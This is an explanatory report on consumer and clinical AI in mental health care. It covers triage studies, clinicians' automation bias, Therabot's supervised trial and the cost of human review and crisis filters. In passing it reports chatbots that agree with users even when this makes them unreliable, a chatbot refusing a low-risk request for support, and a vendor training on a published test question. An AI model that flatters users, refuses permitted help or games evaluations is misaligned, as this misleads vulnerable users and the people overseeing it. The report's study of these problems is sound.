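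The objection to the design has some merit, because the 52% figure depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the question. They required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer without asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, put the same cases to six leading models in several formats. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergency cases. When the models answered a patient-style message, they appeared to under-triage 50% of these cases in their own words and 21% with a single letter. In every apparent free-text failure, the model recommended being seen the same day, which the scoring counted as not urgent enough.

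This does not answer the finding about the banner, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models through the developers' interface, where the banner does not exist. OpenAI may have improved the product since January, and the Mount Sinai team stressed that performance can change with each update, so the figures describe the product at launch.

The replication also found that in 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. That is sensible in the first turn of a conversation, provided the patient comes back. In depression, though, the equivalent advice would be to seek help if things get worse. Anna would have to notice the change herself, so she would be left to make the decisive judgement she had asked for help with.

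Other tests have found gaps in crisis responses. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded comparison of three chatbots, reports that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 40.0% of relevant cases, Gemini in 26.7% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 13.3%. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a RAND comparison in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions of very high or very low risk but varied on those in between. Chatbots can also fail people by being too cautious, as when ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer even a low-risk request for sources of support.

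### What users gain

Professional care is often hard to get. Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to Moore and Grabb's study. In survey data from the American Psychological Association, cited by Hindustan Times, just under half of psychologists reported having no openings, and more than a third did not take insurance. A chatbot is available immediately, even at night. If it persuades people who would otherwise have stayed at home to see a doctor, it may do good despite a fairly high error rate.

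Users often say AI helps with their mental health. A survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues covered American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, have said it helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. These reports should be taken seriously, but they come from people who were still there to respond and who may not recognise a wrong answer.

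Apps also appeal to users because they offer privacy. Anna can describe her mood to one without her family, employer or doctor finding out, and she may find it easier to admit something shameful to software than to a person. In interviews by Song and colleagues, users valued what they experienced as unconditional positive regard, meaning acceptance whatever they said. Users may therefore disclose more of the truth. But willingness to disclose helps only if the user knows what is relevant, and Anna wasn't hiding the birth when she left it out. Privacy also means that nobody close to her can correct the app's answer. The conversation isn't fully private either, since the company that runs the app will usually hold a copy.

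Users feel comfortable with chatbots that accept them, but that acceptance is hard to separate from the agreement that makes chatbots unreliable. Some of Song's interviewees said they spent too much time with the bots. A chatbot that challenged people more might give better advice, but people might confide in it less. The best balance is unclear for someone with mild anxiety, while the case for disagreement is much stronger for someone with delusions.

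The risk of relying on an unchecked answer also depends on what the user asks for. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* accepts that chatbots can help with low-stakes tasks such as explaining medical jargon or preparing questions for an appointment. A mistake in these tasks is likely to be noticed when the patient sees the doctor. But if Anna asks whether she needs an appointment, a falsely reassuring answer may lead her to skip the visit where someone would likely have caught the mistake.

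### What a scripted test cannot show

Most of these studies use messages that researchers wrote. Real users ramble, leave things out and return the next day, and a good system would ask them questions. These differences could make a system perform better or worse in real use than in the studies, and a test with a single scripted message cannot show which effect is larger. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a product that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients can answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow.

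Using software to play the patient does not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their choices of a course of action were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either every choice was right or every choice was wrong. Knowing which scenarios gave the simulated patients trouble was almost no help in predicting where real people would go wrong in naming conditions.

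*DelusionEval* uses real conversations rather than invented patients, but the users never see the new model's replies, so their messages don't change in response. The study therefore cannot show whether a firm answer from GPT-5.4 at the third message would have ended the spiral or sent the user to a more agreeable chatbot.

Published tests also lose their value once companies prepare for them. Talkspace, an online therapy company, trained its chatbot on thousands of possible situations, including a question from the Stanford study. This may make the chatbot safer, but a correct answer to that question no longer shows whether the chatbot would recognise the same danger described in different words.

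None of these tests measured what people with real symptoms did next. Lawsuits over deaths describe the worst outcomes but not how often they occur. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, followed real clients, but clinicians read the chatbot's messages, so the trial doesn't show how safe unsupervised use is. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people who already use chatbots on their own and record whether they sought care, how long they waited and whether they recovered.

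## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Suppose a nurse reads the app's assessment of Anna before anyone acts on it. This review protects Anna only if the nurse notices when the assessment is wrong. In experiments, clinicians catch some of an AI's mistakes and follow many others. They also reject a lot of correct advice, a mistake that gets less attention but can do as much harm.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

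Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite conflicting evidence, produces two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both in psychological practice. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, as when the nurse accepts "mild depression" and sends out the exercises. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, the nurse might never ask about a recent birth because the report doesn't mention it.

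Errors of omission are hard to spot because a reviewer who only looks for false statements may find none. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* describes a test in which ChatGPT advised on a woman who had recently given birth and had insomnia, mood changes and thoughts of harming her baby. ChatGPT recommended better sleep habits, support and a safety assessment, but did not mention postpartum depression, psychosis or urgent psychiatric care.

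The opposite of automation bias is disuse, which means ignoring a machine when it is right. False alarms often cause disuse, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. A heavy workload could make both problems worse, because a busy clinician has less time to check advice and less patience with alerts. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

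A good track record can also make errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

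A language model's confident wording could plausibly increase automation bias, according to the review, but it found no study that tested this directly. German trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* had the same worry, and three recalled a case in which an answer could easily have swayed them.

It may also matter whether clinicians see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* cites research from other areas of health care in which professionals started from the AI's diagnosis and then checked whether the other information matched. This is risky because the same facts can match several diagnoses. Anna's poor sleep, for example, fits both mild depression and a more serious illness after childbirth.

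### Choosing an antidepressant

The best-known psychiatric experiment found both problems. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, with two correct ones for every incorrect one.

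Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinician with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinician with incorrect advice | 0.299 |
| Clinician with any advice, on average | 0.356 |
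| Following every recommendation | 0.667 |

Incorrect advice lowered clinicians' scores by about a sixth, while correct advice made no statistically significant difference. Clinicians would have scored far higher if they had accepted every recommendation, including the wrong ones. In this experiment, they lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

Explanations did not fix this. The score fell to 0.262 when incorrect advice came with a list of the four features of the patient's history supposedly behind it. The clinicians' confidence barely changed between conditions, so asking the nurse how sure she is would be a poor way to find out whether the app's advice has misled her.

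Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were mostly more sceptical of it. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The more familiar clinicians also tended to score lower, as one would expect if they were rejecting advice that was usually right.

The scores do not measure how well psychiatrists prescribe. The experts all came from the north-eastern United States, and other specialists might have rated some drugs differently. Each recommendation also carried a different model's label, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model the way they might with a tool they used every day.

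### Telling clinicians what to do

The wording of advice can affect whether a clinician resists a bad recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they believed he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned he was Muslim.

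Without advice, clinicians showed no measurable bias. Other groups received advice from a language model deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended a specific service, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. Non-experts showed similar effects, so clinical training offered little protection.

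A third version used the same biased model but only flagged the call for a risk of violence, leaving the participant to decide what to do. The racial and religious differences then disappeared. Clinicians were no more likely to choose the police when the biased model raised a flag than when it didn't.

However, flags also influenced clinicians less when the model was unbiased. A direct recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Flags may therefore make it easier for clinicians to ignore good advice as well as bad. The size of the bias effect is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for clinicians only just exclude no effect. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating race and religion outright may have put participants on their guard, hiding a bias they already had.

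Anna's app could apply this finding fairly easily. It could show the nurse that Anna reports a month of low mood and poor sleep, and that the app's questions did not cover pregnancy or childbirth, instead of recommending exercises and another check in four weeks. The nurse would then have to decide what to do, and would know what information was missing.

### Getting clinicians to respond to a warning

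A warning can also fail because nobody acts on it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested two kinds of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). A statistical model used each patient's health record to estimate their risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up that interrupted them or an icon in the patient's on-screen summary.

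| Outcome | Pop-up | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented after that decision | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The pop-up therefore seems to have helped, while the icon was of little or no use. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two alerts, because the researchers could not randomise it.

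Even with the pop-up, clinicians chose not to assess the risk in more than half the visits. This may often have been reasonable, because the average estimated risk was about 3% and clinicians could have had information about the patient that the model lacked. But the trial cannot show whether they dismissed the right alerts. The researchers found no suicide attempts or recorded suicidal thoughts in either group in the following 30 days, and the trial was too small to detect a difference in outcomes.

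Pop-ups also become less effective if clinicians see too many. Only 8% of visits in these clinics triggered an alert of either kind. A lower threshold would have caught more patients at risk but interrupted clinicians more often. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work also depends on how a service handles repeat alerts and how many of the flagged patients its clinicians already know to be at risk.

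### Reviewing a language model's advice

Trials with language models have mostly covered general diagnosis and other specialties, so their percentages may not apply to psychiatry. They do show that training clinicians to use AI is not enough to protect them from its errors.

In summer 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025). All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for the other. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. AI-Rx, a newsletter, reports a gap of 14 percentage points, with the error-free group scoring 84.9%. Both groups had access to AI, so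 the gap reflects the inserted errors, not the use of AI itself.

Advice with references can also mislead clinicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

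In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of the 25 where they did not. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how well the sources appeared to support an answer, so the errors with convincing sources may have been more convincing in other ways too.

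The same physicians also ignored good advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they did not end up with the correct answer. An earlier trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, suggests how much this can limit the benefit of AI. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

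Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring about automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot's report from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that physicians were not just copying its assessment. The physicians also saw the patients in person. But the similarity could equally mean that some physicians ignored the report, and the trial did not insert errors to test whether physicians would notice them.

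### When review does more harm than good

A reviewer who corrects some errors will also introduce a few. The example below uses invented figures to show how the new errors can cancel out the corrections.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 30 of the wrong ones (60%), and mistakenly overturns 19 of the 950 correct ones (2%). That leaves 39 errors, 20 that the reviewer missed and 19 that the reviewer introduced, so the review reduces the number of errors by 11.

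If everything else stays the same, the result depends on the catch rate:

| Wrong recommendations caught | Errors that pass | New errors | Total errors | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 94.1% |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 95.1% |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 | 96.2% |
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 59 | 97.1% |
| 0% | 50 | 19 | 69 | 98.1% |

At a catch rate of 38%, the reviewer corrects 19 errors and creates 19, so review doesn't change the total. Below that rate, the service would make fewer errors without a reviewer. A catch rate of 20% is plausible, since the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were right about that often when the suggestion was wrong.

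A reviewer who misses more of the AI's errors accepts more of its recommendations, so the agreement rate rises as the review gets worse. Physicians' agreement with AI renewals in Utah's prescription pilot therefore cannot by itself show that the renewals were right.

A more accurate AI is also harder to improve by review. If only 1% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer would have 10 errors to find, but overturning 2% of the correct recommendations would create about 20 new ones. Even if the reviewer caught all 10, the service would end up with twice as many errors as before. The reviewer therefore has to be more careful about overruling the AI as it improves.

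These totals weight all errors equally, but in mental health care some errors are more serious than others. If missing a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, review would be worthwhile at any catch rate above about 4%. That ratio might fit a check for suicide risk, where a missed case can be fatal and an unnecessary conversation does little harm. It would not fit a case where overturning a correct recommendation means stopping a medicine that is working.

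### When the reviewer sees only what the AI collected

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on what they can see as well as how carefully they look. Some of the app's errors contradict the conversation. For instance, the app might rate Anna's depression as mild although her answers suggest otherwise. A nurse who reads the conversation can catch this. Other errors come from facts the app never collected, such as the birth, and the nurse can't catch these by reading the conversation more carefully.

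Continuing with the invented figures, suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations contradict the conversation and 20 depend on facts missing from it. A nurse who also has independent information, such as the medical record, catches 60% of each kind, or 30 errors in all. Without that information, and with the same diligence, she catches 18 of the first 30 and none of the other 20, so her catch rate falls to 36%. If she still overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, those new errors and the 32 she missed add up to 51, one more than with no review.

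An experienced nurse might notice that nobody had asked about pregnancy and phone Anna. The call would help because it would give the nurse information that did not come through the app. But the difficulty of checking can also discourage people from trying. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The nurse might then miss some errors that she could have found in the conversation.

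A written record leaves out some information even when the questions are good. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) warns that an AI summary can be wrong because the system lacked access to the patient's facial expression, tone of voice or gestures. A reviewer who reads only the summary lacks these cues too.

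How much this matters probably depends on the condition. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, language models rated transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 108 early-career clinicians rated the full recordings. For the depression interview, GPT-5.1 rated 81% of items correctly, and the clinicians averaged 79%. So a transcript can preserve much of what a clinician needs. But the models marked items as "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did, especially items that depended on observing the patient.

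Clinicians can also lose their independent source of information over time. The Utah guidance points out that therapists who come to rely on AI transcripts may stop taking notes and mentally reviewing sessions. They need their own memory of a session to notice when the transcript is wrong.

### Conditions under which review helped

The Vanderbilt pop-up worked under fairly specific conditions. It appeared at the start of the visit, for a small share of patients, and prompted the clinician to talk with the patient about suicide risk. The clinician could do this straight away, and the conversation produced new information. Wilimitis and colleagues used the same hospital's model when they found support for combining a model with face-to-face screening.

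Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's can also reduce over-reliance, according to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that if the therapist's diagnosis differs from the AI's, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, which is a reason to re-examine both. In Anna's case, the nurse would read her record and talk to her before opening the app's assessment.

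However, the order may matter less than this suggests. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Review also works better when checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer takes much less effort than working it out. This may be why the explanations in the antidepressant experiment didn't help. They listed facts about the patient, but a clinician still had to work out whether the drug was suitable. An explanation that linked "mild" to Anna's exact answers would at least let the nurse check that label quickly.

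Finally, a warning about a particular case can direct clinicians' attention to where it is needed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for the advice on each case. This group scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the advice.

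Half the cases contained errors, far more than in a usable service, so the benefit may be smaller when mistakes are rare and the light is nearly always green. The ratings also came from three other language models. If those models were given only Anna's conversation, they would lack information about the birth too, and could easily rate "mild depression" as reliable.

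## What does human supervision of a therapy chatbot involve?

A therapy chatbot is harder to supervise than a single assessment of Anna, which a nurse can check before anyone acts on it. The chatbot may exchange hundreds of messages with her, some in the middle of the night, and she expects each reply within seconds. Staff could approve every reply before she sees it, but the conversation would then move only as fast as they could read. Researchers have mostly let the chatbot answer by itself, with people checking afterwards or stepping in when software detects a crisis.

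### The Therabot trial

The best-documented example is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. It runs on language models trained on expert-curated dialogues from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one.

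The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. People on the waiting list were free to look for other treatment.

According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because the comparison group, who were on a waiting list, improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, reports both groups' scores on a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points without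 it, a difference of 3.5 points. At eight weeks the difference was 3.7. A fall of five points counts as clinically meaningful. The average user's score fell by more than that, but Therabot itself probably accounted for less than five points.

After four weeks, the differences for anxiety and weight concerns were just over 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. But participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already receiving treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told The Dartmouth (*Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025) that the improvements were similar in size to those from a full course of in-person therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it did not test that comparison.

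### What the staff did

Trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages.

Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how a separate model looked for signs of a crisis while people used Therabot. When it found one, a button flashed on the user's screen, linking to the emergency number, the 988 suicide and crisis line and a text service. A member of staff called or texted the user to assess the danger and arrange more care if necessary. Meanwhile, Therabot continued the conversation, even if the user refused the call. Jacobson thought that shutting down a conversation the person was willing to have could do serious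 harm. Some alarms were false, for example when people talked about death but did not intend to act on it.

Therabot's supervision therefore combined review after the fact with escalation, and a harmful reply would have reached the user before staff could act.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people with access, although some people may have needed more than one. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, so staff intervened about once for every 940 messages and spent most of their time reading conversations that needed no action.

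These counts don't show how quickly staff reached people, or what would have happened if staff hadn't reached them. They are also hard to compare across trials, because a low count could mean either a safer chatbot or less attentive staff.

Supervision continued until people stopped using the bot. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, told Valley News (2026) that some users had formed a bond with Therabot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

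### Why the result does not extend to an unsupervised bot

The trial is reasonable evidence that Therabot and its staff together helped people more than a waiting list did. The staff probably contributed little to the average improvement, since 28 interventions among 106 people are unlikely to account for a 3.5-point difference. Knowing that researchers were reading their messages may have encouraged some people to keep going, but an unsupervised Therabot could plausibly still have relieved many people's symptoms.

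Therabot's safety is much less certain, because it depends on rare events, and those are the cases in which staff stepped in. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a study of another chatbot, cites the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. That result reflects the bot and the staff together. On 13 occasions Therabot had already sent something that staff felt they had to correct, and on 15 staff contacted someone who might have been in danger. Perhaps none of these cases would have ended badly without staff, but the trial cannot show whether that is true, because nobody used Therabot without supervision.

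A trial of this size without staff would not have established that the chatbot is safe unsupervised either. If none of 106 people comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, at the conventional 95% confidence limit. At that rate, about 2,800 of every 100,000 similar users would come to serious harm.

Heinz concluded, "No generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care." In Geisel School of Medicine's *Researchers Weigh the Use of AI for Mental Health*, he says the reason is that nobody can guarantee how a generative model will respond in a particular situation.

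The results also do not extend to other chatbots, as Jacobson has stressed. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies. Valley News found two unrelated products with the same name, one that analyses chat logs for relationship problems and one that tracks moods. Anyone who signs up for a "Therabot" outside a study is using software that this trial did not test.

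### How other studies supervised their chatbots

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. Most of the chatbots had some technical safeguard, but human oversight was limited, crisis referral was mostly underdeveloped and few studies systematically monitored harm. The failures the studies documented included chatbots missing suicidal thoughts and giving inaccurate clinical information.

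Some trials relied mainly on software. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative AI version or a rule-based version of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, for two weeks. In the generative version, a filter screened each user's message before it reached the language model, and further checks limited what the model could send back. Unlike human reviewers, software can run these checks before every reply without slowing the conversation, but it can act only on problems its designers anticipated.

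Someone can watch a conversation live without supervising it. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, two of the three groups chatted with a bot for an hour. The researchers monitored the logs in real time, but their stated purpose was to make sure each chat lasted at least 50 minutes.

The clearest account of response times comes from *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with no control group. The researchers gave 125 adults a prototype made by their employer, Spring Health. A classifier monitored the conversations, and a clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to phone the user. Ten people triggered an alert in two weeks, and the clinicians decided that none of them needed a call. The study had excluded anyone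 with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so real emergencies should have been rare.

In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a chatbot accompanied group therapy. Therapists could read students' exchanges with it, and the software was set to alert them to any mention of self-harm or abuse. It sent no alerts. Students also had periodic check-ins with a person, which gave a therapist another chance to notice any problem the software missed.

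| Study | Who or what watched | How soon they could act | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff read every reply | After the reply, with a call or text in a crisis | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections |
| Woebot | Software screened every message, and researchers monitored adverse events | Before the reply, for the software | Success of the software's safeguards, assessed after the trial |
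| Afghan women | Researchers followed the logs | During the chat | Minimum chat length enforced |
| Spring Health | Clinicians read flagged transcripts | Within two hours of an alert | 10 alerts, no calls |
| Student group therapy | Therapists could read exchanges and receive alerts | Immediate follow-up planned | No alerts |

None of these studies varied the level of supervision. The Woebot trial varied the software. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. They found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety, though the trial may have been too small and too short to detect them. Jacobson next plans to compare Therabot with human therapists, which would not isolate the effect of supervision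 either.

A trial of human supervision would give everyone the same chatbot and randomly vary how much of each conversation staff read. It would have to be very large to measure serious harm directly. For example, if closer supervision halved a harm that otherwise affected one user in 1,000, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could instead compare how many dangerous exchanges staff found and how long they took to respond. Researchers would also face an ethical limit, because they could hardly ignore someone they saw was in danger just to preserve the comparison.

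### How many reviewers would ChatGPT need?

Reading everything is feasible with 106 users, but not with hundreds of millions. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In September 2026, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rate has stayed the same, the workload is:

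- 1.2 billion × 0.15% = 1.8 million people a week
- 1.8 million × 5 minutes = 150,000 hours
- 150,000 hours ÷ 40 hours = 3,750 full-time reviewers

The rate is the weakest part of this calculation. It is almost a year old, and OpenAI warned that it could change substantially as the company's methods and users changed. It also covers only explicit indicators, so it might miss someone who only hints at suicide.

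The other assumptions mostly make the job look easier than it is. The calculation assumes one review per person per week and reviewers who spend their whole 40-hour week reading, with no leave, training or breaks. Five minutes might be enough to read a flagged passage, but not to talk to the person. If one in ten needed a half-hour call, that would take another 90,000 hours a week, or 2,250 more staff. The staff would have to cover every time zone and many languages, and would often need to know each person's location.

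Even so, a company of OpenAI's size could employ 3,750 reviewers. Supervision like Therabot's would require far more. Spending just one minute a week on each user's conversations would take 500,000 full-time reviewers.

Supervision is easier for smaller products. About 8% of participants in the Spring Health pilot triggered an alert over two weeks. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would have about 4,000 alerts a week, which eight or nine reviewers could read at five minutes each. Reading every conversation would take nearly 1,000 reviewers, assuming people used the service as much as Therabot's participants did and reading a conversation took a quarter of the time the user spent on it. A therapy company could therefore afford to hire people to respond to alerts, although it would need more than nine to cover nights and weekends.

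Supervision at night matters because a chatbot's constant availability, which is part of its appeal, means that a crisis can begin while the supervisors are asleep. Dominic Candido, a psychologist interviewed by Valley News who has no connection with Therabot, also worries that people will become dependent on a tool they can consult at any hour. He deliberately limits his own availability between sessions to emergencies.

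According to OpenAI's 2025 announcement, more than 170 clinicians helped with tasks such as writing ideal responses and rating the model's replies, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses about serious situations. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines and had software move sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures could improve replies for many users, but the clinicians were judging the model's general behavior rather than monitoring individual users. Their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%, so adding reviewers would not remove all doubt about which replies need correcting.

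### What an automatic filter hides

The figure of 3,750 reviewers assumes a perfect filter, which flags all 1.8 million people at risk and nobody else. Real filters miss some people at risk and flag some who are not, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Because such a small share of users are at risk, even a low rate of false alarms produces a very large number of false alarms. The table uses invented accuracy figures to show the size of the problem, again assuming that each flagged person takes five minutes to review.

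| Filter | At-risk people flagged | Other people flagged | At-risk people missed | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.8 million | 0 | 0 | 3,750 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 1.26 million | 1.2 million | 540,000 | 5,100 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of others | 1.62 million | 12 million | 180,000 | 28,300 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% of others | 1.78 million | 59.9 million | 18,000 | 128,500 |

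With the 90% filter, about seven in eight flags are false alarms. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss flags too quickly, much as clinicians learn to ignore pop-up alerts.

The missed cases are a more serious problem because no reviewer ever sees them. If staff respond to every alert within minutes, the service's records will look excellent even if the filter has missed 180,000 people that week. The Spring Health pilot has the same limitation. The ten people flagged did not need a call, but someone would have to read the other 115 people's conversations to find out whether any of them did.

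A service can estimate how many cases its filter misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this is slow when cases are rare. With the 90% filter, about one unflagged user in 6,600 would be a missed case, so a sample of 10,000 users would probably contain only one or two. Finding 100 missed cases would mean checking about 660,000 users, a week's work for almost 1,400 reviewers. Reading conversations that the filter almost flagged would find missed cases faster, but it would not find those the filter scored as clearly safe. A second monitor might find some of these if its mistakes differ from the filter's. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes one such tool and argues that mental health chatbots need continuous oversight that is independent of the chatbot.

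A filter also limits which kinds of problem reviewers can notice. Almost half the interventions in the Therabot trial corrected the bot's own replies, and a filter that flagged only users in crisis would probably have missed most of those errors. It would also correctly skip Anna's conversation, because she was not in crisis, so no reviewer could notice the missing question about childbirth.

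## How much human review should come before AI acts alone?

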